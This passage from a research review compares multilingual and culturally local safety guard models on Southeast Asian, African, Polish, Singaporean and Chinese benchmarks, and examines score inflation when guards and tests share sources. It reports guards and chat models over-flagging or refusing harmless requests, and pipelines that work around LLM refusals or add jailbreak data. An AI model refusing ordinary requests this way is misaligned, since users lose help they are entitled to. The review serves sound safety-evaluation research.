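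High scores are difficult on this subset because of how the researchers built it. They kept only requests that GPT-4o had answered, which removed those it had refused as harmful. Only 22% of the remaining prompts are labeled "harmful", while another 52% are labeled "sensitive", meaning borderline. Sensitive prompts count as safe in the main scores, so a guard can do well only by ranking harmful prompts above them.

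Burmese also has too much influence on the local-language average. It counts for one seventh of the score but has only eight harmful prompts, and PolyGuard-Qwen's AUPRC on Burmese is 3.0.

The benchmark paper also reports scores for some models with the sensitive prompts excluded, but not for Qwen3Guard or the largest ShieldGemma. The next table averages those scores over the six countries other than Myanmar. It includes Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model from the family Meta used to build Llama Guard 3.

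| Model | Clear taboo cases, English | Clear taboo cases, local languages |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 91.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 83.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Random ranking | 51 | 51 |

In English, all four models score within about one point of each other, so PolyGuard's mostly translated training data did not make it worse than the others at recognizing Southeast Asian taboos. In local languages, PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 score eight or nine points lower than they do in English, while ShieldGemma's score does not drop.

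#### Is translated training data the cause?

It is hard to blame translated training data for PolyGuard's loss, because PolyGuard had no training data in five of these six languages. Its scores in those five were 2 to 16 points lower than in English. In Thai, the only one of the six with training data, its score was 6 points lower, so translations may have helped a little there.

The base model is a better explanation. Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 have nearly identical scores, even though only Llama Guard 3 was trained as a guard. ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2, which may handle Southeast Asian languages better. Size does not explain ShieldGemma's lead, since even its 2-billion-parameter version scored 51.8 in local languages on the full set of taboo prompts, above all three of the larger guards trained on multilingual data. Running plain Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on the same prompts would be a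 simple test of the base-model explanation.

These results don't show whether native training data would work better than translations. To find out, someone would have to train the same base model on each kind of data and test both versions on these prompts.

ShieldGemma's advantage is also narrow. On the corrected translations of English safety datasets, ShieldGemma 27B scored 82.5 in local languages, compared with 90.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 91.0 for Qwen3Guard. It also did worse than both at judging chatbot replies to the taboo prompts, which matters more for a grader. On these replies in local languages, Qwen3Guard scored 71.1, Llama Guard 3 65.2, PolyGuard-Qwen 61.4 and ShieldGemma 27B 58.2. Sensitive replies count as harmful and make up 85% of the harmful class, so this ranking mostly reflects how readily each guard flags borderline text.

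At its default threshold, PolyGuard has a different weakness, false positives. It flagged 22% of the clearly safe taboo prompts in English and 46% in local languages, compared with 2% and 9% for Llama Guard 3. A company using PolyGuard in Southeast Asia might block many harmless questions about local customs.

#### A rule that the guards do not have

The annotators also required text to be appropriate to the country's traditions as well as its regulations, a rule that Llama Guard 3's policy lacks. They labeled a question about how to violate Myanmar's alms-giving traditions as harmful. Llama Guard 3 classified it as safe, which is reasonable under a policy about crimes, hate and other listed hazards. The annotators' judgments would be hard for an outsider to predict. For example, they accepted a newsletter saying that people may touch monks without asking, but Llama Guard 3 flagged it.

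Tasawong and colleagues told three general-purpose LLMs to consider the country's cultural norms. On taboo prompts in local languages, this raised Gemma-SEA-LION's score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 2.7. Gemma-SEA-LION has extensive pretraining on Southeast Asian text. The instruction did not specify the norms, so it could help only a model that had already learned them. A guard would need both the rule and the local knowledge to apply it.

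### Polish text under a familiar harm policy

PL-Guard largely avoids this policy mismatch because Krasnodębska and colleagues used Llama Guard's harm categories, as PolyGuard's developers had. The test consists mostly of chatbot replies. The table gives macro F1 on the test's clean and noisy versions.

| Guard | Clean Polish | Noisy Polish |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 |
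| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |

Polish is one of PolyGuard's training languages, but Llama Guard 3 does not officially support it. PolyGuard-Qwen leads the English-trained WildGuard by 16 points on clean text, and its score drops less when the text is noisy. A guard trained mostly on translations can do well on untranslated text when the policy is familiar and the language is in its training data.

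However, PL-Guard contains little that is specific to Poland. The researchers generated the harmful questions from general risk categories and attack styles. They deliberately included topics that people in Poland often discuss, but only in the safe questions. The test also contains no text from real users.

The labels may also favor some guards, because annotators who were correcting Llama Guard's verdicts could easily have left plausible mistakes in place. Such mistakes could raise the scores of Llama Guard 3 and of PolyGuard, whose training labels came partly from Llama Guard 3. This may account for part of their lead over WildGuard, but it would not explain why PolyGuard-Qwen beat Llama Guard 3 by eight points.

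Krasnodębska and colleagues also machine-translated the test into English, and Llama Guard 3's score fell from 0.840 to 0.786, even though English is its main language. The translation, whose quality nobody checked, may have blurred some of the harmful content.

### African languages

#### AfriGuard

The prompts that Azime and colleagues call "native" are corrected machine translations of English prompts about local scenarios. Each scenario has two safe and two harmful prompts, and the test set has about 1,000 prompts per language. In one scenario, criminals pose as aid organizations helping refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One of its safe prompts asks how to register a charity there, and one of its harmful prompts asks for a phishing email that appears to come from the UN refugee agency's Goma office.

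A guard needs to understand Swahili to catch the second prompt, but very little about Goma. AfriGuard is therefore closer to the in-the-wild prompts from Southeast Asia than to the taboo prompts, yet the guards did far worse on it. Nearly half scored 53.1% or less on weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and harmful classes, weighted by class size. Flipping a coin would give about 50% on a test with equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts. ShieldGemma 9B averaged 53.1% in African languages, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored lower.

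Llama Guard models and WildGuard more often missed harm, while the other guards, including ShieldGemma and PolyGuard, more often flagged safe prompts. Azime and colleagues do not name Qwen3Guard among the guards.

Every prompt also exists in English, and models that were better at identifying harmful requests often had a larger gap between English and African languages, partly because a guard that is already close to guessing in English cannot get much worse. Among general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which had additional pretraining in African languages, averaged 90.6%, so a fairly small model that knows the languages can do the task.

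The guards' scores may also reflect the prompts the researchers used. Azime and colleagues describe giving all models standard instructions that allowed only "safe" or "unsafe" as an answer. ShieldGemma's own format asks for "yes" or "no", so the standard instructions would have differed from the format it was trained on. That could explain why ShieldGemma flagged too much in African languages but hardly any safe prompts in Southeast Asian ones. Repeating the test with each guard's own format would show whether the format caused this difference.

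The guards did even worse at naming the type of harm from a list of ten categories, with F1 scores all below 55.1%. They often did worst on systemic risk and ethical risk, two categories that the researchers developed partly from African policy papers. Ethical risk includes manipulation that may be legal, which fits poorly with guards whose policies focus on crimes.

#### UbuntuGuard

UbuntuGuard is the only one of these tests that gives the guard a written policy for each conversation. In an earlier project led by Google, 155 professionals from six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions meant to expose failures in AI systems. For UbuntuGuard, Abdullahi and colleagues took some of the English questions and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond to each. Two other LLMs then wrote conversations of three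 to five turns in which the chatbot either followed the rules or broke at least one.

The researchers used Google Translate to translate both the rules and the conversations into African languages, then removed poor translations using an automated quality score. To choose the cutoff, they had one native speaker each of Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba review 20 examples. They dropped Tumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, because its translations scored close to zero. A test that depends on translation cannot cover the languages that translation systems handle worst, and guards may be weakest in those languages too.

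The table gives F1 scores for five guards, including the English-trained NemoGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model designed to apply the user's policy.

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
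| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |

The first four guards already do badly in English, mainly because their harm policies are fixed. For example, one of the original questions concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from disease. A UbuntuGuard policy might require the chatbot to correct that belief, and a chatbot that didn't would break the policy without committing any offense on Llama Guard 3's list. General-purpose models with no guard training didn't have this problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2 in English, almost twice as high as Llama Guard 3.

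PolyGuard is the only guard in the table whose score improves outside English, but it may not be classifying the conversations any better. If half the conversations break the policy, as the design suggests, flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7, higher than any of the four fixed-policy guards scored. Abdullahi and colleagues found that PolyGuard missed more violations in English than in African languages. It may flag more content in languages it handles poorly, as it did with safe taboo prompts in Southeast Asia.

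GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B shows the effect of language more clearly, because it applies the policy almost perfectly in English. Its score falls by 12 points when the conversation is in an African language, and by another 7 when the policy is too. Poor translation probably contributes to the second drop. Before the final filtering, quality scores averaged 92% for the Igbo conversations but only 43% for the Igbo policies.

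Performance also depends on the language. With everything in the local language, models misclassified 44% of conversations in Nyanja and 42% in Luganda, compared with 24% in Swahili. All these conversations were translated with Google Translate, which may have caused some of the mistakes.

### Aya Red-teaming has no safe prompts

PolyGuard-Qwen does much better than Llama Guard 3 on Aya Red-teaming, with an F1 of 95.46 against 80.89. Native speakers wrote the test prompts in their own languages, so the result is strong evidence against the claim that guards trained on translations can't recognize harm in natively written text. However, every prompt in the dataset is harmful, so F1 reflects only recall. The scores correspond to PolyGuard-Qwen catching 91% of the prompts and Llama Guard 3 catching 68%.

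PolyGuard's tendency to flag too much therefore cannot lower its score here. The dataset also favors PolyGuard because its training data includes six of the eight languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish), all but Filipino and Serbian.

Still, PolyGuard's higher recall is probably real. On the in-the-wild prompts from Southeast Asia, which are split evenly between safe and harmful, it also caught about 20 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3, with few false alarms. PolyGuard seems to be more sensitive at default thresholds, whether or not the language was in its training data.

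Aya Red-teaming could provide more information about local knowledge than these overall scores do. Its writers marked each harm as global, meaning that people almost anywhere would recognize it, or local to a particular culture. Comparing a guard's recall on the two groups within each language would show whether it misses local harms more often. Safe counterparts to these prompts, written by the same people, would make it possible to measure false alarms too.

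### When the harm policy is itself local

Guards can disagree on Qwen's in-house test of Chinese political content because their policies differ, a problem that better sampling cannot solve. Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive falsehoods includes false claims about government actions and historical events. Llama Guard 3's closest category covers false information about elections, and PolyGuard inherited Llama Guard 3's categories. If Qwen3Guard flags a false claim about a Chinese official and Llama Guard 3 does not, Llama Guard 3 may have failed to recognize the official or the claim, or it may have correctly applied a policy that allows the claim.

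Qwen wrote the policy, trained the guard and built the test. If Qwen3Guard outperforms other guards, the reason could therefore be knowledge of Chinese politics, a policy that matches the labels, or test data that resembles its training data. Native Chinese training text is only one possible source of that knowledge. Even a perfect score would not show that Qwen3Guard's judgments match those of Chinese speakers in general, because people in Taipei, Singapore and Beijing may disagree about which political claims are false and whether a chatbot should block them.

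To help tell whether a guard misunderstood a text or followed a different rule, researchers could test guards on Chinese political text that every policy forbids. For example, a threat to kill an official could refer to the official only by a nickname common on Chinese social media. A guard that caught the threat when it used the official's full name but missed it with the nickname would lack local knowledge. Researchers could also follow UbuntuGuard and give the same written policy to models that can apply one. Neither method would show whose policy is right.

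## Can adapted or synthetic local data stand in for natively collected data?

Adapted or synthetic local data can partly stand in for natively collected data. LLMs can write local scenarios that native speakers find believable, and guards trained on LLM-written local data do well when a request is clearly harmful. These guards are less reliable on local taboos, and there is little evidence that LLMs can supply the slang and coded insults of real conversations.

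The table shows five projects that replace different parts of native collection. None of them trained the same guard on synthetic and natively collected text from the same place, so any comparison between the two is indirect. MSafeTemp is the dataset behind *How I Aligned Your Model*.

| Project | Scenarios | Wording in the local language | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | English examples, some adapted by an LLM | Google Translate | English labels, checked by LLMs |
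| MSafeTemp | English examples, some with local names added by an LLM | LLM translation | Copied from English |
| SEA-Guard | LLM | LLM | LLM |
| AfriGuard | LLM | Google Translate, corrected by native speakers | Native speakers |
| LionGuard 2 | Mostly forum users | Mostly forum users | Three LLMs |

### CultureGuard: rewriting English examples

NVIDIA built CultureGuard to extend an English safety dataset to Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai without human writers or annotators. The process in *CultureGuard* works like this:

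1. An LLM separates generic examples from culture-bound ones. A question about how to rob a house is generic, while a request for another joke about Jews is culture-bound.
2. Another LLM, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrites each culture-bound example in English for the target culture. For India, the request becomes one for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. The researchers chose Mixtral partly because it did not refuse to rewrite harmful text.
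3. A jury of four models, including PolyGuard, labels the rewritten example. The researchers keep it only if the majority label matches the original one.
4. Google Translate puts the generic and rewritten examples into the target language.
5. The researchers translate the result back into English and run an English guard on both English versions. They drop the example if the two labels differ. An LLM judge also removes the worst translations.

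The back-translation check would catch the mistranslation of "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", because the English guard would label the back-translated request harmless. But it would miss the error when "snow", used as slang for cocaine, is translated word for word. The Thai word translates back to "snow", so the English guard gives the same label, even though a Thai reader would see only a question about the weather.

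A more serious limitation of the jury is that the researchers discard the examples it disagrees with instead of relabeling them. For example, if Mixtral turns a harmless joke about an American president into one about the Thai king, and the jury decides that the new joke is harmful, they discard it. The dataset therefore loses cases where American and Thai norms differ, which are the ones a guard for Thailand most needs.

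Adaptation happens before translation, so it cannot add local slang. The researchers acknowledge that Mixtral sometimes returned text unchanged or made "superficial adaptations that lack deep cultural nuance." GPT-4o rated the quality of the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average.

#### How much adaptation helped

NVIDIA's earlier English guard averaged an F1 of 64.22 on eight multilingual tests. Training the same base model on plain translations raised the average by about 17 points, to 81.69, and adding cultural adaptation raised it by about one more, to 82.78. This comparison isolates the effect of translation better than the earlier one between WildGuard and PolyGuard, because the guards here share a base model and an English source dataset.

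| Test | Plain translation | With cultural adaptation | Plus jailbreak data | Plus quality filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard's test, prompts | 84.84 | 85.58 | 85.43 | 85.15 |
| CultureGuard's test, replies | 85.46 | 85.56 | 84.57 | 85.48 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 74.85 | 78.88 | 79.35 | 79.25 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, replies | 71.38 | 70.82 | 73.44 | 72.89 |
| RTP-LX | 90.39 | 89.87 | 89.97 | 91.49 |
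| MultiJail | 92.91 | 93.69 | 93.94 | 95.36 |
| XSafety | 59.88 | 62.90 | 62.77 | 66.97 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 93.81 | 94.90 | 95.52 | 96.79 |
| Average | 81.69 | 82.78 | 83.12 | 84.17 |

About four fifths of the gain from adaptation comes from the PolyGuardPrompts prompts and XSafety. Both are translations, so a guard needs little local knowledge to do well on them. The average gain on the other six tests was only 0.27 points. Scores fell slightly on RTP-LX, whose translators replaced American references with local ones. On Aya Red-teaming, the only test here that native speakers wrote from scratch, the score rose by 1.09 points, which corresponds to catching about 90% of harmful prompts instead of 88%.

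Adaptation may therefore have helped for reasons other than local knowledge. The jury could have removed some mislabeled examples, or the rewrites could have made the training data more varied. Training on the rewrites without the jury's filter would help separate these explanations.

The tests may also measure local knowledge poorly. In another experiment, a guard trained on four languages averaged 78.6 on PolyGuardPrompts prompts in 17 languages, and one trained on 12 averaged 79.0. If the prompts depended heavily on each country's culture, the eight extra languages should have helped more.

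The researchers then added 10,000 synthetic English jailbreaks and their translations. This raised the overall average by only 0.34 points, but the score on a separate set of jailbreak prompts rose from 88.5 to 91.5.

CultureGuard's quality filtering added another 1.05 points to the average, almost as much as cultural adaptation. PolyGuard had mixed results from removing poor translations, but its filter considered only translation quality, while CultureGuard's also removes examples whose label seems to have changed. Wrong labels may therefore do more damage than clumsy wording, although the two projects also used different data and base models.

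### SEA-Guard: writing local examples from scratch

*SEA-Guard* starts with a list of requirements instead of English examples. The list covers every combination of seven countries, 53 topics, eight kinds of request and three labels (safe, sensitive and harmful), or 8,904 in total. One combination is a sensitive request for a recommendation about religious food prohibitions in Singapore.

An LLM turns each combination into detailed guidelines, like those written for human annotators. Gemma-SEA-LION, an LLM adapted to Southeast Asia, then writes prompts in English and the local language from the viewpoints of six personas, ranging from a foreign visitor to a local child. The guidelines make this model less likely to refuse to write harmful prompts. Four LLMs write the replies.

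#### Labels from repeated reasoning

To label an example, an LLM reasons about it ten times. Each time, it chooses one of five verdicts, which count as 0 (safe), 0.25, 0.5 (sensitive), 0.75 or 1 (harmful). The harm score h is the average of the ten verdicts s₁ to s₁₀:

h = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10

An example is labeled safe if h is below 0.33, harmful if h is above 0.66, and sensitive otherwise. If four passes give 0.5, four give 0.75 and two give 1, then h is 0.7 and the label is "harmful". Repeated passes can reveal uncertainty that a single confident answer would hide. Using ten passes instead of one raised Gemma-SEA-LION's AUPRC from 62.7 to 65.4 on taboo prompts in local languages from SEA-SafeguardBench.

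The researchers discarded examples whose label differed from the one requested or whose content did not fit the country. This filter can miss a misunderstanding that affects both the prompt and its label. For example, an LLM that wrongly classifies a Thai custom as offensive may write a "harmful" prompt about it and then label that prompt harmful.

#### Removing easy clues

Synthetic safety data often phrases safe requests as questions and harmful ones as commands, so a guard could learn to recognize commands instead of harm. To reduce such clues, one team used a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and scores each word by how strongly it is associated with a label. The team repeatedly removed the 0.2% of examples that this model classified correctly with the most confidence.

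Removing examples cut the dataset from 1 million to 870,000 per language. A guard trained on the smaller set did about as well as one trained on the full set. Even 200,000 examples per language gave a competitive average score, though the researchers preferred the larger set for its coverage of rare cases.

#### What native speakers found

Thirty-two native speakers then reviewed 100 examples each. They rated 79.5% as high quality, with correct labels and natural writing. Another 12.3% had correct labels but weaker writing, and 8.2% were poor in both respects.

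The Burmese data was much worse than average. The researchers say that most of the poor examples were in Burmese. If the percentages cover all 3,200 reviewed examples, about 264 were poor. Burmese had only four reviewers and therefore about 400 reviewed examples, so at least a third of those would have been poor. Some mixed Burmese with Thai and English, which led to wrong labels.

#### Scores on local and general tests

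The table gives AUPRC in local languages on SEA-SafeguardBench. The general prompts are corrected translations of English safety data.

| Model | In-the-wild prompts | Taboo prompts | Replies to taboo prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-4B | 98.8 | 61.2 | 69.4 | 92.6 |
| SEA-Guard-8B | 98.6 | 59.0 | 71.3 | 93.0 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 99.0 | 61.7 | 73.2 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.0 | 47.6 | 71.1 | 91.0 |
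| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B | 97.4 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 88.5 |

SEA-Guard-12B scores higher than Qwen3Guard in every column, and by 14 points on taboo prompts. But Gemma-SEA-LION, the LLM that generated SEA-Guard's training prompts, scored higher on taboo prompts than any of the guards, even though it was not fine-tuned as a guard. SEA-Guard's training may have transferred much of this LLM's knowledge to smaller models, but it does not seem to have added knowledge of taboos that the LLM lacked.

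The improvement over the base model is also uncertain. SEA-Guard-12B is built on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Tasawong and colleagues found that, without guard training, the 4-billion and 27-billion versions scored 51.1 and 65.3 on taboo prompts in local languages. SEA-Guard-12B scored 61.7, between the two, so its base model might have scored almost as well before training.

At default thresholds, SEA-Guard-12B flags too many safe prompts. It flagged 29.9% of the safe general prompts in English, compared with 12.0% for Llama Guard 3. On taboo prompts in English, its F1 was 45.6, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 49.4. A company would probably need to raise the threshold before using SEA-Guard-12B as a filter.

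All five SEA-Guard researchers also created SEA-SafeguardBench. SEA-Guard's training data uses the same three labels as the benchmark. Its labeling instructions also count disrespect for cultural practices as harmful, much like the benchmark's rule about local traditions. Llama Guard 3's policy has no such rule. The team also tried other base models but chose those that did well on the test sets, which can make the final scores higher than they would be on new data.

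SEA-Guard also did well on general safety tests, although its developers used no general safety datasets. On a machine-translated version of WildGuardMix in Southeast Asian languages, SEA-Guard-12B scored 96.9 and Qwen3Guard scored 94.4. In preliminary experiments, adding general safety data lowered performance on cultural content. The researchers think this shifted the training data toward general topics, but they give no figures. More safety data may therefore not always improve a local guard.

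### Guards trained on AfriGuard

Azime and colleagues trained a small guard for ten African languages, with 270 million parameters, on top of AfroXLMR, a language model adapted to African languages. They used two datasets. The training portion of AfriGuard has about 9,600 prompts in African languages, along with English versions. AfriGuard-XL is a synthetic extension in English that covers 40 countries and has no human labels.

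Azime and colleagues describe the small guard's performance as competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times as large. This is a low bar, because ShieldGemma does little better than chance on AfriGuard's African-language prompts. The small guard also had the advantage of training on prompts made by the same process as the test prompts, although the test scenarios were new. The researchers left a comparison of the two datasets for future work, so it is unclear whether the human-labeled examples helped more than the synthetic ones.

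The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual chat model, on local examples that paired safe prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. Its weighted F1 in classifying AfriGuard's test prompts in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The training examples had no explicit "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so the model must have learned the distinction from the answers and refusals. The researchers did not compare local examples with general ones, so data about other countries might have helped just as much.

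### MSafeTemp: filling templates with local names

*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) describes a pipeline that removes the harmful words from a request before an LLM translates or adapts it, so that the LLM doesn't refuse. In a request for help making a drug, for example, an LLM replaces the drug's name with a blank labeled "illicit substance". The LLM translates the remaining template, then fills the blank in the target language with a harmful item, a harmless one or, where it fits, a local name. The local names come from a "cultural card", an LLM-written list of a culture's groups, institutions and events.

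The 1.8 million training prompts, in 44 languages, were made from 2,500 English prompts, and the 216,486 test prompts, in 60 languages, from another 200. Only about 97,000 of the training prompts, or 5%, belong to the localized set. Most of the rest are translated templates with different general-purpose words in the blanks.

This pipeline trains chat models to refuse harmful requests and has not been used to train a guard. On the multilingual test, Apertus-8B complied with 10.3% of harmful requests before training and 1.4% afterward. Olmo-3-7B's compliance rate fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

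The labels would need more checking before anyone used them to train a guard. Each prompt's harm label comes from its English source, and human reviewers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels in a sample but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some versions labeled harmless still read as harmful because the LLM had only softened them or made them fictional. A guard trained on such examples could learn to miss harmful requests.

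With the rest of the wording fixed, requests with local names and requests with general names got harmful answers from the chat models about equally often, but the names affected which requests the models answered. Of the requests that got harmful answers with at least one kind of name, only 40% to 45% got them with both. Some of this difference may be unrelated to culture, because replacing one general-purpose word with another could also change whether a model complied.

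### LionGuard 2: real comments from Singapore

LionGuard 2 comes closest to native collection. Tan and colleagues trained it on 26,207 texts, of which 78% are comments from Singaporean forums, 8% are comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as chatbot requests, and the rest are public English data. The words and topics are mostly native, but the labels come from three LLMs. The team chose these models from six candidates for their agreement with six human annotators, then dropped every text on which the three disagreed.

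Local comments can also improve an existing guard. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, a Singaporean safety benchmark, the standard Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 55.2, while a version the team fine-tuned on Singlish text scored 89.8. Some of this gain probably came from learning the Singaporean harm policy rather than the dialect.

The GPT-4o-mini translations the team discarded also allow a direct comparison between original and machine-translated comments. The table shows F1 scores on the Tamil portions of three Singaporean benchmarks for versions of the classifier trained on different mixtures.

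| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final LionGuard 2: 85% Singlish, 15% English | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish plus Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The classifier learned more about harmful Tamil from the original Singlish comments than from Tamil translations of them. Adding the translations to the Singlish comments also lowered its score on all three tests. The loss of toxicity in translation, which the team suspected, is a better explanation than unnatural wording. RabakBench's Tamil sentences are LLM translations too, so unnatural wording is unlikely to be the main reason.

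LionGuard 2 also did well on 391 difficult cases that native speakers wrote and collected for the team. It beat its nearest competitor by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay, although its training data had no text entirely in either language, only words mixed into Singlish.

LionGuard 2's local training did not prepare it for every Singaporean subject. On SEA-SafeguardBench's English prompts about Singaporean taboos, it had an AUPRC of 32.1, compared with 44.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 52.2 for SEA-Guard-12B. One explanation is that the forum comments in its training data show how Singaporeans insult each other but contain few requests for help breaking a custom. A missing rule is a less likely explanation, because its harm policy has a category that includes socially unacceptable conduct.

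### What native speakers add

LLMs seem able to write believable scenarios for many countries. When Azime and colleagues asked native speakers to review AfriGuard's scenarios, nine of the ten language groups rated at least 98.8% of them plausible and culturally authentic. The exception was Wolof, spoken in Senegal, at about 85%.

However, the reviewers could judge only what the LLM had proposed, so they could not tell how many local scams or political tensions it had left out. Asking people to suggest topics reduces this problem. Tasawong and colleagues collected 1,338 topics this way for SEA-SafeguardBench, while SEA-Guard's prompts all came from 53 broad headings. Checking how many of the 1,338 topics appear in SEA-Guard's training data would give an idea of what the LLM missed.

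Prompts can also be fluent without native writers, though not equally in every language, as SEA-Guard's Burmese examples show. Reviewers gave MSafeTemp's prompts an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. But a natural sentence may still lack the words people use in real insults. *LionGuard* (2024), which describes the first version of the Singaporean classifier, includes a comment that uses "CECA", the name of a trade agreement between India and Singapore, as an insult for Indians. The local classifier flagged the comment, while Llama Guard and two commercial filters missed it. An LLM adapting English insults might never produce this one.

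Local training has limits here too. The same classifier missed a comment that called immigrants leeches, while Llama Guard caught it. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often each kind of error happens.

Human labels matter most when the right answer is uncertain. For AfriGuard's prompts, all three annotators agreed on 98.8% of the safe and harmful labels, after groups with low agreement rechecked their work. LLMs could probably label many such clear-cut prompts well enough. People disagree more about taboos, and automated pipelines tend to remove disputed examples. CultureGuard drops an example when the jury rejects its original label, and LionGuard 2 drops one when its three LLMs disagree. Bielik Guard could instead learn from the disagreement, because its labels reflect how volunteers' judgments were split.

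So far, human involvement has most clearly helped by supplying real coded language, correcting LLM labels and recording where people disagree. It is still unproven that native text trains a better guard than equally local text written by an LLM. LionGuard 2 found a 35-point advantage from local comments, but it compared them with public English datasets, not with LLM-written text about Singapore.

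## What does a score mean when the grader was trained on data resembling the benchmark?

A score from such a grader is good evidence about text that resembles the benchmark and weaker evidence about other text. A more serious danger is that the grader's training data and the benchmark leave out the same harms. The grader then looks accurate on the benchmark, and the LLMs it grades look safer than they are.

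Training data can resemble a test in several ways, often more than one at once.

| What the two share | Example | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the same items | A detector tested on public data that it may have trained on | Memory of the labels |
| A source, but not the items | PolyGuard on PolyGuardPrompts | Familiar topics, phrasing and labeling habits |
| A translation system | Qwen3Guard on tests translated with Qwen-MT | Familiar translationese |
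| A labeler | A guard trained on GPT-4o's labels, on a test that GPT-4o labeled | Copying the labeler's mistakes |
| A harm policy | Qwen3Guard on Qwen's test of political content | The same view of borderline cases |

### The same items

The most extreme result concerns a detector of prompt injection, text meant to override an AI system's instructions. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 examples from the JBB-Behaviors set. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization.

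The zero is more likely due to a difference in task. JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, and there is no particular reason for a prompt-injection detector to flag a plain request for malware. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested what appears to be the same detector on other datasets, and the detector caught none of the harmful requests there either. A low score on new data suggests memorization only if the new data tests the same task.

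Overlap between the training data and the benchmark is also less damaging for a grader than for an LLM under test. An LLM trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can repeat the answers. A grader has to judge new replies, so remembering a prompt does not give it the verdict. But if nearly all the training replies to a prompt were harmful, the grader might wrongly flag a cautious new reply to the same prompt.

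### Different items from one source

PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of the WildGuardMix test set, and most of PolyGuard's training data comes from the WildGuardMix training set. The benchmark and the training data share a labeling panel and harm categories, and differ mainly in their translators. Kumar and colleagues call the benchmark "in-distribution."

PolyGuard leads Aegis-Defensive, an NVIDIA guard, by about 21 points on this benchmark, with an F1 on harmful prompts of 87.1 compared with 66.5. On the researchers' suite of 12 results from other datasets, its average lead is only about 4 points (74.9 compared with 70.5). The suite may favor Aegis-Defensive a little, because four of the 12 results use labels based on the Aegis harm policy.

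A guard model can help label a benchmark and use the same categories without scoring high on it. Llama Guard 3 did both for PolyGuardPrompts, but its F1 on harmful prompts is only 68.0.

#### How much a shared source can inflate a score

Fomin measured the effect directly, though with simpler classifiers than guards. These were linear probes, which read an LLM's internal activity, trained to separate malicious from harmless prompts in 18 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the other 17, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four LLMs, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

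A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Some datasets were entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to get the label right. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on a group of datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so one-sided datasets cannot fully explain the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, failed to close the gap.

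On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 25.4 points, so readers cannot correct PolyGuard's score on PolyGuardPrompts by subtracting a fixed amount. Fomin's results may also not apply to PolyGuard, because many of the datasets concern prompt injection and a fully fine-tuned guard may behave differently from a probe.

Items from the same source can share vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) examined 26 public safety datasets, including PolyGuardMix, PolyGuardPrompts and CultureGuard's data. They could test 14 of the 26 with a bag-of-words model, which separated the labels with an AUC of at least 0.70 in all 14 and close to 1.00 in the easiest. A probe trained on 32 examples reached 0.90 or more on half of them.

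Some words that predict a dataset's labels are fair evidence, since a request that mentions counterfeit money is more likely to be harmful. Others may reflect the writing habits of the people or LLMs that wrote the dataset. A guard that learns those habits will do well on held-out items from the same source but worse on what users type.

### The same translator

Qwen translated four English tests into Chinese with Qwen-MT, the system that also translated Qwen3Guard's training data. If Qwen3Guard had learned to rely on Qwen-MT's phrasing, these tests would inflate its scores. But Qwen probably translated from Chinese, among other languages, in which case little of the guard's Chinese training text came from Qwen-MT.

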